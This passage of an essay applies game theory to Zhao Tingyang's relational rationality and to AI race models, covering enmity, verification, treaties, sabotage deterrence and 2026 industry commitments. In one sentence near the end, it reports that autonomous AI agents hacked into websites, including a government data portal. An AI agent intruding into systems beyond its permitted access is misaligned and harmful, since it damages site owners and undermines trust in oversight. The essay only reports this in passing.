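Cooperation was limited and depended on the payoffs. Across the six prisoner's dilemmas, 30% of first movers cooperated. Among second movers, 31% cooperated after the first mover cooperated and 6% after the first mover defected. Only 18% of first movers cooperated when the payoff was 45 for joint cooperation and 90 for cheating, compared with 43% when the payoffs were 75 and 80.

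Van Leeuwen and Alger used these choices to estimate how much weight each person put on the Kantian motive, while allowing for dislike of earning less or more than the other player. They excluded 24 people whose choices the model could not describe sensibly. Among the other 112, the median weight was 0.10 and the average 0.13. When they sorted people into two or three groups with similar motives, every group had a weight between 0.09 and 0.15, and no group was purely selfish. When they assumed that each extra euro is worth less than the one before, the weights rose to between 0.17 and 0.24. Adding a taste for repaying kindness and unkindness hardly changed the Kantian weight.

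These weights are too small to produce cooperation on their own. Even 0.24 falls just short of the 1/4 at which a Homo moralis begins to cooperate in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. But they may matter in combination with other motives. In the model with two groups, the larger group, about 62% of people, had a Kantian weight of 0.10 and lost 0.35 points of satisfaction for every point by which they were ahead. The following calculation is a reconstruction that applies these estimates to the prisoner's dilemma table. Such a person values cheating a cooperator at 2.85, since 5 × 0.9 is 4.5, being ahead by 5 subtracts 1.75, and the Kantian part adds 0.1. Cooperating is worth 3, so this person prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Without the Kantian weight, cheating would be worth 3.25, more than cooperating.

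This person is in a stag hunt, but they also dislike being behind, with a weight of 0.12 for each point, and would need to be about 90% sure the other player will cooperate before doing so themselves. Motives like these could explain why strangers in a laboratory sometimes cooperate and why they stop so easily.

The participants played anonymously for small sums, and no history of conflict influenced their guesses about one another. The experiment is good evidence that people have such motives, but poor evidence of how strong those motives would be in a minister or chief executive dealing with a rival.

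### Zhao's reply

Zhao rejected both of the standpoints Gosepath asked about. He said that economists and political scientists treat collective rationality as the sum of individual rationality, but that this sum is often irrational. He attributed the problem to individual reasoners seeing the world from one position and putting that position first. Relational rationality means considering a matter in all its possible relations with everyone. As an example, he said that love is a relation, not an opinion.

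The first part of this is true but does not count against game theory. Since the 1950s, game theorists have used the prisoner's dilemma as the standard proof that individually rational choices can add up to a bad result. They disagree with Zhao only about the remedy. The claim that economists always treat the collective as a sum is also unfair, since team reasoners do not.

Zhao's point that serious conflicts divide hearts more than minds is more promising. He thinks rational discussion can clear up small misunderstandings but cannot settle a religious conflict or a clash of civilisations. A game theorist will correctly reply that payoffs can include hatred, but including it shows that Zhao's point has some merit.

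The following arithmetic is a reconstruction. Suppose each player minds the other's success and subtracts from their own payoff a fraction *h* of what the other gets. If *h* is 0.4 in the stag hunt, two stag hunters each value their result at 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. A player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag values the result at the full 3, because the other gets nothing. If both hunt hare, each values the result at 1.8. Hunting hare is now better whatever the other does, although both would still rather share the stag than both hunt hare. Hostility turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma for any *h* between 1/4 and 1.

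Hostility also makes it harder to sustain cooperation through the threat of retaliation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players must give the next round a weight of at least (2 + 3*h*)/(4 + *h*) for cooperation to last. This threshold is the usual 50% with no hostility, about 65% when *h* is 1/4, about 78% when *h* is 1/2 and 100% when *h* is 1, so players who want to hurt each other as much as they want to help themselves will never cooperate, however patient they are.

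Retaliation, reputation and contracts do not change *h*. They give hostile players a reason to behave well towards each other, and the reason has to be stronger the more hostile the players are. Zhao wants to reduce the hostility first. In this example, doing so benefits even a selfish player, provided that both players do it. It is not dangerous either, because a player who stops resenting the other's success can still hunt hare until the other becomes more trustworthy.

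It is less clear that becoming less hostile requires a new kind of rationality. Gauthier asked which character it is in a person's interest to have, and we can ask the same about feelings towards a rival. The answer may be "less hostile ones", and individual rationality is enough to reach it. But people rarely stop hating an enemy because they have calculated that they would be better off. Zhao is right that better reasoning cannot change feelings by itself, but relational rationality is also a form of reasoning, so the same limit applies to it.

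### What is left of the claim to originality

Zhao's general argument against self-interest has many precedents. Kant asked what would happen if everybody acted alike, and Roemer, as well as Alger and Weibull, formalized the question. The idea that rational people consider how others will respond is central to the theory of repeated games, where players cooperate because they expect retaliation if they cheat. Gauthier made cooperation conditional on the other person's character, and Bacharach and Sugden explained how individuals can reason as a group. All these versions are more precise than Zhao's, and anyone can calculate where they apply and where they fail.

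Roemer's optimiser, the team reasoner and the later Gauthier all aim at the best available result for the players together, whereas Zhao wants people to aim first at the least hostility. These aims can conflict. Suppose two rivals could run a joint project with a nine in ten chance of bringing each of them 6 and a one in ten chance of collapsing into a bitter dispute that would leave each with −10. If they keep their distance, each gets a safe 4. The joint project is worth 4.4 to each on average, so a Kantian optimiser or a team reasoner who goes by averages will choose it, while someone who puts mutual safety first will keep their distance.

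A sufficiently cautious team would make the same choice as Zhao, so even here the difference is one of degree. It still matters in practice, because someone who follows Zhao will care less about how much rivals could gain by working together and more about what might turn them into enemies.

Zhao also wants rivals to change their relationship. He told Pfannkuche that under relational rationality each person's happiness is a function of their relationships. In game theory terms, the payoffs depend on the players' relationship, which they can change before they play. Most of the theories described here start from fixed payoffs and look for a way to cooperate despite them. Economists, including Alger and Weibull, do study how preferences change, but they mostly treat this as something that happens to people over generations, whereas Zhao wants rivals to change theirs on purpose.

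Zhao therefore claims more than his arguments support when he says that relational rationality is independent of the other kinds and cannot be reduced to them. Pfannkuche asked what it can do that individual rationality cannot. The most defensible answer is the modest one that relational rationality directs attention to hostility, which a self-interested player has good reason to reduce but may take for granted.

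## Whether less hostility would make an AI race safer

Under relational rationality, rivals should reduce hostility before pursuing their own gain. One way to test this advice on an AI race is to use a model that represents hostility as a number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented such a model when a race to build powerful AI was still hypothetical. The model is simple and leaves out a great deal, but many later models build on it.

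### Enmity in the early model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI is safe equals the winner's safety level; otherwise it causes a disaster.

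A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

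- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
- Its AI is less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. This gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = 0.5, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.25. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles safety to 0.5, and an enmity of 0.25 gives full safety. At that point neither team wants to cut its precautions, even though nobody is checking.

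Relational rationality mainly advises reducing enmity between competitors, and enmity has been a parameter in a standard model of AI races since 2013. The model shows how much reducing enmity would help, but not how to do it. Armstrong and colleagues, who built the model, suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims, but their equations include none of these measures.

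Enmity is also broader than hostility in Zhao's sense, because it covers everything that makes a rival's safe win worse than one's own, including lost profits and fear of what the winner would do. Two companies that wish each other well could still have an enmity close to 1 if the winner would take the whole market. Goodwill would do little to lower it, but sharing the winnings would help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such sharing to the model as a promise to give away much of any enormous profit.

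### If only one side becomes friendlier

Zhao speaks of the "mutual minimization of hostility" in an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their model does not cover the case where only one side becomes less hostile. The arithmetic below is a reconstruction that extends the model to that case.

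When the same two teams each have an enmity of 1 and a safety level of 0.25, the risk of disaster is 75%. If one team's enmity falls to 0.25 and its rival knows this, the friendlier team raises its safety level to about 0.52. The hostile team raises its own to about 0.42, because it no longer has to cut so many corners to keep up. The risk of disaster falls to 55%. The friendlier team now wins only about a third of the time, but its chance of winning safely rises from 12.5% to about 17%. The hostile team's chance of winning safely rises more, to about 28%.

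If the hostile team doesn't notice that its rival has become friendlier, it keeps its safety level at 0.25. The friendlier team chooses a safety level of about 0.38, and its chance of a safe win falls to 10.5%. The risk of disaster falls only to 71%. Most of the benefit of one-sided goodwill comes from the rival's response, so a team that privately stops resenting its rival achieves little. If both teams lower their enmity to 0.25, the risk disappears.

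### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, because they would rarely win otherwise. If capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, because if the leader were more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut safety and overtake.

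For two teams and μ = 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but by very different amounts. When each team knows only its own capability, cutting enmity by three quarters lowers the risk by just 10 percentage points.

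Building trust usually requires openness, which is dangerous in this model. Armstrong and colleagues mention this conflict in a footnote, where they observe that secrecy can get in the way of agreements. In the table, two fully hostile teams with no information about capabilities face a risk of 75%. If opening up to each other reveals all their capabilities, it makes the race safer only if it also lowers enmity below about 0.67.

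More teams also make the race more dangerous if no team knows any team's capability, or if every team knows them all. With no knowledge of capabilities and an enmity of 0.25, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, while two would choose full safety. Five teams would choose full safety only if enmity fell to 0.1. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, more teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak.

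Later work has qualified the result about information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that a country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, while a country that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. They find that public information is usually safer than private information, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to slow down together. Some secrecy seems unavoidable, because companies use new systems internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this as a delay before rivals can see what a firm has built.

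### Later models of enmity

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The same is true if the lagging state is not very capable, however adversarial the rivals are. Lowering hostility therefore matters most when the lagging state is capable enough to be a threat.

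In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that either pause or race to build superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In place of enmity, they use a "winner's advantage", *W*, from 0 to 1. They say *W* reflects hostility, but also how far the benefits of superintelligence spread to the loser and how quickly a win turns into military power.

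Their formulas show the effect of a smaller advantage. Suppose two equally capable countries are in a race that a small lead would probably decide (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model). If the advantage *W* is 1, each will pause when the other does only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If *W* is 0.7, this threshold falls to 0.8 times. The threshold for pausing even if the rival races is higher, at about 8.9 times when *W* is 1 and 5.9 times when *W* is 0.7. Between the lower and higher thresholds, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the result depends on trust.

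If catastrophe looks bad enough to the leader but not to the laggard, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The case is difficult for Zhao because the leader's restraint gives the laggard its chance.

None of these models reverses the finding that lower enmity makes a race safer, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests a limit to the benefit. In its account, firms race because they discount the future, ignore the share of the danger that falls on others, and want to beat their rivals. Less hostility would mainly weaken the third reason, so an impatient developer with no enemies could still neglect safety.

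Han and colleagues (2019) model an AI race without enmity in *To regulate or not*. Careful developers use extra resources on safety, while careless ones move faster but risk a setback. Han and colleagues find that in long races, under some conditions, society benefits from encouraging risk-taking because it gains more from faster progress than it loses from the setbacks.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

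Lower hostility can make an AI race safer by changing what the rivals want or by making them more willing to trust each other. Trust alone is enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but not in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is sure the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

Removing hostility does not change the prisoner's dilemma table in the opening section either, because its players are already indifferent to each other. They would need goodwill to cooperate. If each player adds a fraction *g* of the other's payoff to their own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3*g* and cheating them is worth 5, so cooperating is better only if *g* is more than two thirds. Minimising hostility, taken literally, would only raise *g* to zero.

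It therefore matters which game an AI race is. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue that it could be either. In their model, two countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most important tasks, and one of them is certain to succeed. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

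Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and a stag hunt if it is less.

A reconstruction shows how much trust each country needs. Accelerating gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* if its rival is careful, and (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) if its rival also accelerates. A country should therefore be careful only if its confidence in its rival is at least

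(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*

If *A* = 10, *x* = 0.25, *c* = 1 and *B* = 2, the formula gives a required confidence of 200%. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so reassurance is useless. If *B* rises to 7, because the loser shares more of the benefits or has less to fear, the required confidence is 75%, the same as for the stag hunters. If *B* is 9, it is 25%. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing first turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, then lowers the confidence the stag hunt requires.

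*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two countries end up sabotaging each other, a worse outcome than mutual racing, although both would grow fastest by cooperating.

### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They start by assuming, as people who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and mainly want to survive. If so, a rival that saw itself losing might attack before the project was finished. The technology would also have to advance extremely fast to be decisive, which would make it harder to control.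 And the few people who controlled it could dominate their own country. They conclude that each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it knew the other would not.

Even so, the trust required can be very high. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure of China's restraint. If it thought domination was half as bad as extinction, 80% would be enough, assuming that China kept control of its system. The 80% figure is a reconstruction, but it shows how less fear of a rival could reduce the trust required.

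Their argument is weakest on the concentration of power. Concentrated power endangers citizens, but the people who would hold it might welcome it, and they often decide whether to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Building it alone is tempting only if the expected benefit of winning outweighs the expected harm of doom, meaning loss of control over the AI. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt whenever the risk of doom is above 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose.

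This seems to contradict the models in which enmity or the gap between *A* and *B* is crucial. But in those models somebody always builds the AI, so a country that does not win must lose, whereas in the forum post both sides can stop for good. If a permanent pause is possible, fear of a rival affects only how much trust a country needs before it will pause. If powerful AI is coming anyway, fear of losing is also a reason to cheat a careful rival.

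The post also contains one case in which less fear of losing does not help. If the risk of doom is low and losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer racing to a joint pause, a situation game theorists call deadlock. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and the risk of doom is 4%. If the rivals fear each other and losing is worth −1, racing together is worth −0.36 to each side, and both would want a treaty to pause. If they are friendlier and losing is worth 0, racing together is worth 0.12, and neither would want one.

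### Is it a race at all?

Babic and Wong (2026), of the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that "AI race" is a misnomer, because a race is for something that only one side can have. One country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, and anyone can download and run the open models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Babic and Wong think the situation looks more like a stag hunt, in which the reward for cooperating is shared commercial gains and the prevention of mistakes, such as a conflict that escalates because one side overestimates the other.

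Two countries can share the use of AI, but they can't both have the military advantage of being first to build a much stronger system, if there is such an advantage. Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on the payoffs, not just the kind of resource, and countries that agree AI models are easy to share could still disagree about how much it matters to be ahead. Babic and Wong's argument is most convincing for trade and everyday products, and least convincing for superintelligence.

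### Zhao's own stag hunt

Zhao also uses the image of a stag hunt, but he means something different. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) treats Rousseau's story as a model of the social contract. The hunters in it want the same stag and have to decide whether to rely on each other.

In *The Whirlpool That Produced China* (English translation 2024), Zhao uses the stag hunt to explain how China grew. The stag is the Central Plain, the heartland of ancient China, with its wealth and culture. The surrounding peoples competed for it, and the contest drew them into a whirlpool that was very hard to leave. Over time, in Zhao's account, the tianxia idea turned their rivalry into one order with many cultures. The book's subtitle, *Stag Hunting on the Central Plain*, echoes a Chinese idiom for fighting over the throne.

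Zhao's whirlpool is closer to an AI race than Rousseau's stag hunt is, because its players compete for a prize that attracts more and more of them. It is also less reassuring, because extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The peoples of the Central Plain could fight for centuries and still form one civilisation, but an AI disaster might leave rivals no time to merge. Zhao does not apply the whirlpool to AI, so this comparison is a reconstruction.

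The image also raises the problem of who ends up at the centre. Zarrow complains that Zhao "refuses to admit" that a Sinocentric, authoritarian world order would be so terrible. He adds that defenders of tianxia promise only that China will never act immorally, not that it will refrain from dominating others. Enmity depends partly on what each side expects the other to do after winning, so a promise that the winner will be benevolent lowers enmity only among people who already trust the winner.

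### Does talk of a race change behaviour?

If an AI race is a stag hunt, talk could matter a great deal, because it affects the rivals' confidence in each other. A speech that lowered the hunters' confidence from 80% to 70%, below the 75% they need, would end the hunt even though the payoffs had not changed. Babic and Wong worry about this effect when they criticise American leaders for describing AI as a contest that one side must win.

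People in the industry have used the language of a race to justify working faster. Abraham and colleagues cite a report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI team to work 60 hours a week and called this necessary to win the race to AGI. This does not show that the language caused the haste, since a company with strong competitors has reason to hurry whatever its leaders call the situation.

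*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in a short, stylised race. The researchers varied only the size of the risk each player ran by being unsafe. Players' choices were also affected by how the opponent behaved, whether they were ahead or behind, and how the first round went. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they need confirmation. The researchers also kept the rivalry the same throughout and did not test different ways of describing it.

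If the finding about falling behind is correct, the most dangerous race talk may be the claim that a rival is about to take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of losing control above 10% if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. Even without hostility, such a claim can lead a country to overestimate its rival and cut safety to keep up with progress the rival has not made.

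## Whether rivals would keep their word without enforcement

Less hostility makes rivals more willing to promise restraint, but the promise also has to hold when one of them could gain by breaking it. In Berlin, Müller asked what would keep cooperation going in that situation. She had noticed that Zhao's book praises people who rescue one another, which suggested that he was hoping for altruism, but she also asked whether a central authority might have to come before altruism.

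### Zhao's answer

According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhao began with how societies have acquired stable rules, either from old customs that people accept without discussion or from laws that a strong power lays down. He thought modern societies had weakened both, because they dismiss inherited customs as irrational or unfair, fear political authority, and give every individual equal and absolute rights. In his view, people hate having a dictator over them but enjoy being small dictators within the limits of their own rights. He said he was not attacking individual rights, but he thought a society built on claims to absolute rights cannot settle its conflicts.

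He did not trust political authority, altruism or majorities to fill the gap. He said that rulers come from the public, and that many members of the public would like to rule. He thought altruism was too rare, and too fragile to hold up under pressure. He attributed the good record of European democracy to European countries' high level of development.

That left institutions that combine knowledge with voting, which he calls "smart democracy". He told Müller he prefers them because a constitution, as he understands it, is a contract between a government and all its people, and among the people themselves, and no existing constitution has had everyone's consent. Since unanimity is almost impossible, he thinks a system in which reason decides comes closest to it. This might explain why a country ought to accept a ruling it dislikes, but it doesn't explain why the country would actually do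 so, which is what Müller wanted to know.

Zhao conceded that he had no practical strategy and doubted that any theory is sure to work in practice, since social change may be harder to predict than earthquakes or epidemics. That modesty is fair, but Müller had asked for more than a practical plan. Whether a cooperator would do better by cheating is a question about the theory itself, and game theorists can answer it for any table of payoffs.

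Zhao's work contains two hints of an answer, and both point towards enforcement. The first is his idea that people can forfeit a human right by violating the same right in others. This is a form of conditional cooperation, but someone has to judge who violated what. The second is historical. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that the first Qin emperor originally wanted to rebuild the tianxia system after his conquests, but that his minister Li Si argued against it. Li Si said a centralised state would be smaller than all under heaven but would give its ruler more real power, and would not break up again into warring lords. Zhao called this an irresistible reason, and it is close to the answer Hobbes would have given Müller.

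### How quickly cheating has to come to light

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can last if each player values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This assumes players notice a defection at once. A developer that shortened its safety tests might hide it for months, and its rivals might see only that it was releasing models faster.

The calculations here are reconstructions that use the payoffs from the opening section. Suppose nobody notices a cheat for *k* rounds. The cheat gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards, while an honest player gets 3 throughout. If δ is the weight on the next round, the cheat's total is

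5(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) + δᵏ(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ)

The honest player's total is 3/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With immediate discovery (*k* = 1), δ must be at least 0.5. This minimum rises to about 0.71 with a delay of two rounds, 0.84 with four, and 0.94 with twelve.

The quantity δᵏ is the weight a player gives today to the moment when retaliation will begin. To deter a violation, inspectors must be able to uncover it before that weight falls below half. A system that needs two years to uncover a violation could restrain a government that cares at least half as much about events two years away as about today's, but not a company whose investors expect someone to win the market within a year.

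When players are hostile, a breach must be discovered sooner for cooperation to survive. The table gives the longest delay that cooperation can survive for different values of *h*, which is again the fraction of the rival's payoff that a hostile player subtracts from their own.

| Weight on the next round | No hostility | *h* = 1/4 | *h* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 6 rounds | 4 rounds | 2 rounds |
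| δ = 0.95 | 13 rounds | 8 rounds | 4 rounds |

Relational rationality therefore makes slow and imperfect inspection more likely to be enough. If a round is a month and δ is 0.95, two rivals who halve their hostility from 1/2 to 1/4 can rely on inspectors who take eight months to discover cheating, whereas before they needed inspectors who took four. Rivals still need inspection, because even players with no hostility will cheat if discovery takes too long.

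Inspectors also do not have to catch every violation. Suppose each round of cheating has a chance *d* of being discovered, and retaliation follows in the next round. Cooperation then lasts if δ is at least 1/(1 + *d*). The chance of discovery must be at least about 11% for a player with a δ of 0.9 and about 67% for a player with a δ of 0.6.

Mistaken accusations can also end cooperation. If players retaliate forever after an accusation and each round carries a 5% chance of a false alarm, cooperation has only a 29% chance of lasting 24 rounds. Rivals who cannot observe each other's actions clearly need a way to ask questions before they retaliate.

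All these thresholds assume that the game goes on. Suppose cheating has a chance *q* of giving the cheat a decisive lead before anyone notices, and that the winner then gets 5 in every later round because nobody can retaliate. Cooperation then requires δᵏ to be at least 1/(2(1 − *q*)). If *q* is one in four, the threshold rises from a half to two thirds. If *q* is one in two, it reaches 1, and patience cannot help, because a patient player also values the lasting victory more. If victory is worth 9 a round instead of 5, a one-in-four chance is enough to rule out cooperation.

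The players act on their beliefs about *q*, whatever its true value. Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) A government that takes this literally has little reason to fear punishment after winning, so only something that takes effect before then can restrain it.

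### Inspecting computers and companies

Several mechanisms could shorten the delay, such as verifying the computing that goes into a model. Training the most capable systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months and use a great deal of electricity, so a developer would struggle to hide the whole operation. Inspectors could count the chips, check where they are, and compare the developer's declared training runs with the chips' records.

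A one-sided verification system may already exist. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, report that the United States allowed some Nvidia and AMD chips back into China in 2025 on conditions that included "location verification" and paying the American government about 15% of the revenue. Lu and Cai, of Tongji University in Shanghai, see this arrangement as a way to control China. A system that reassured both sides would have to cover American data centres as well.

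The main objection to monitoring computing power is that it does not show how careful a company is. Inspectors might confirm how many chips a company used and still not know whether it had tested the finished model for dangerous abilities. Limits on computing also go out of date. By Lu and Cai's account, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close to leading Western models on some tests with about a twentieth of the computing cost of training GPT-4. Dangerous projects that need less computing can stay hidden longer.

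Outside evaluators working inside a company could watch the tests and find out whether managers had overruled a warning, which chip inspectors would miss. They might also avoid a problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where rivals who know one another's capabilities can end up taking more risks. An evaluator could confirm that a company had completed its tests without revealing how powerful its AI system was.

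But the company decides whether to let evaluators in and can usually send them away. Evaluators who can't stop a release can only report what they have seen, and they may be reluctant to offend a company whose cooperation they need. The problem is worse between countries, since American developers would be unlikely to give free access to their offices to evaluators trusted by Beijing, or Chinese developers to evaluators trusted by Washington.

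### Conditional promises and treaties

Rivals can also promise to be careful on condition that the others are. In the prisoner's dilemma, signing such a promise is safe because neither player risks being careful alone and getting 0. If the other player refuses to sign, the promise never takes effect and both get 1, as they would have anyway. If both sign and keep the promise, each gets 3.

This solves the problem of who goes first but not Müller's, because a player who secretly breaks the promise once it is in force still gets 5. Conditional promises therefore need inspectors as much as unconditional ones do.

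No court can make a great power comply with a treaty, even one that defines the violations, names the inspectors and sets out the penalties, so the other parties have to be ready to respond. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their sites. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Its main remedy for the alleged cheating was to stop cooperating itself, as players do in the repeated game.

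Lu and Cai, like Cai Cuihong, think AI makes this harder because outsiders cannot judge what a rival has. They say each side therefore tends to assume the worst about the other's military AI. Lu and Cai recommend governance centred on mutual trust and carried out through rules. Their own analysis suggests that rules should come before trust, since trust is scarce because neither side can see what the other is doing.

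Lu and Cai's practical proposals are more modest. The United States and China could agree on red lines for autonomous weapons and AI-driven attacks, use compatible methods for testing models, and keep a crisis line open. Universities and companies could keep talking when governments will not. Lu and Cai note that Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft Research continued to work together during the tensions of Trump's first term. Such contacts can help each side understand the other, but universities and companies cannot make commitments on behalf of their countries' militaries.

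Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would have no reason to seek sole control of the most powerful AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, physically attack data centres.

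Sabotage could stop a cheater before it won, whereas punishment comes afterwards, so sabotage might work even in a single-round game. Suppose a rival sabotages a reckless project with probability *s*, which leaves the reckless developer with 1 instead of 5. Cheating a careful rival is then worth 5 − 4*s* on average, and being careful is worth 3, so care is better if *s* is above 1/2. If rivals also sabotage careful projects by mistake with probability *f*, leaving those developers with 1 too, *s* has to be above (1 + *f*)/2. A 20% error rate raises the requirement from 50% to 60%. The saboteur also has to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one in time to stop it.

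The chief objection is that rivals might not keep their word without enforcement. The race is dangerous to begin with because they have difficulty seeing each other's work. But threatening sabotage to enforce an agreement would lead states to hide their data centres or move them underground, which would make every other kind of inspection harder. Damaging buildings would not erase what researchers have learned, and a physical attack on another great power's territory might start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

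Zhao would object to deterrence on other grounds, since he told the Berlin meeting that real politics is the art of turning enemies into friends. Deterrence does leave the hostility in place, so it has to work every time. But rivals can survive a rivalry without resolving it. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades and never fought a nuclear war, and few people would have advised either of them to disarm first and make friends afterwards.

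Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since raised a different worry, writing in an essay of 22 November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If governments came to believe this, winning the race would look much less valuable to them, and there would be less to deter.

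### What the companies promised in 2026

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and no longer committed to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. No competitor had promised anything in return, and no outsider could enforce Anthropic's promise, so the company could change it by editing its own document. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this choice for a player who expects to be the only careful one, although Anthropic at least made the change publicly, so its rivals had no hidden change to discover.

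In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This is reciprocity with one player going first, which is easier here because letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. Reputation gives both companies a reason to keep their word, since each would be embarrassed to send its evaluators home while the other's stayed. Fear probably helped as well, since OpenAI acknowledged that year that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, as The Straits Times notes.

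On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It also covers oversight rather than speed, so a company could comply fully and still race as fast as before.

The central authority in Müller's question already exists here. All six companies are subject to American law, and Congress could turn the accord into a statute with inspectors and fines. Trump prefers that it not do so, and in Shenzhen he spoke against "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. A company that would gladly slow down if its competitors had to do the same still has no law that requires them to.

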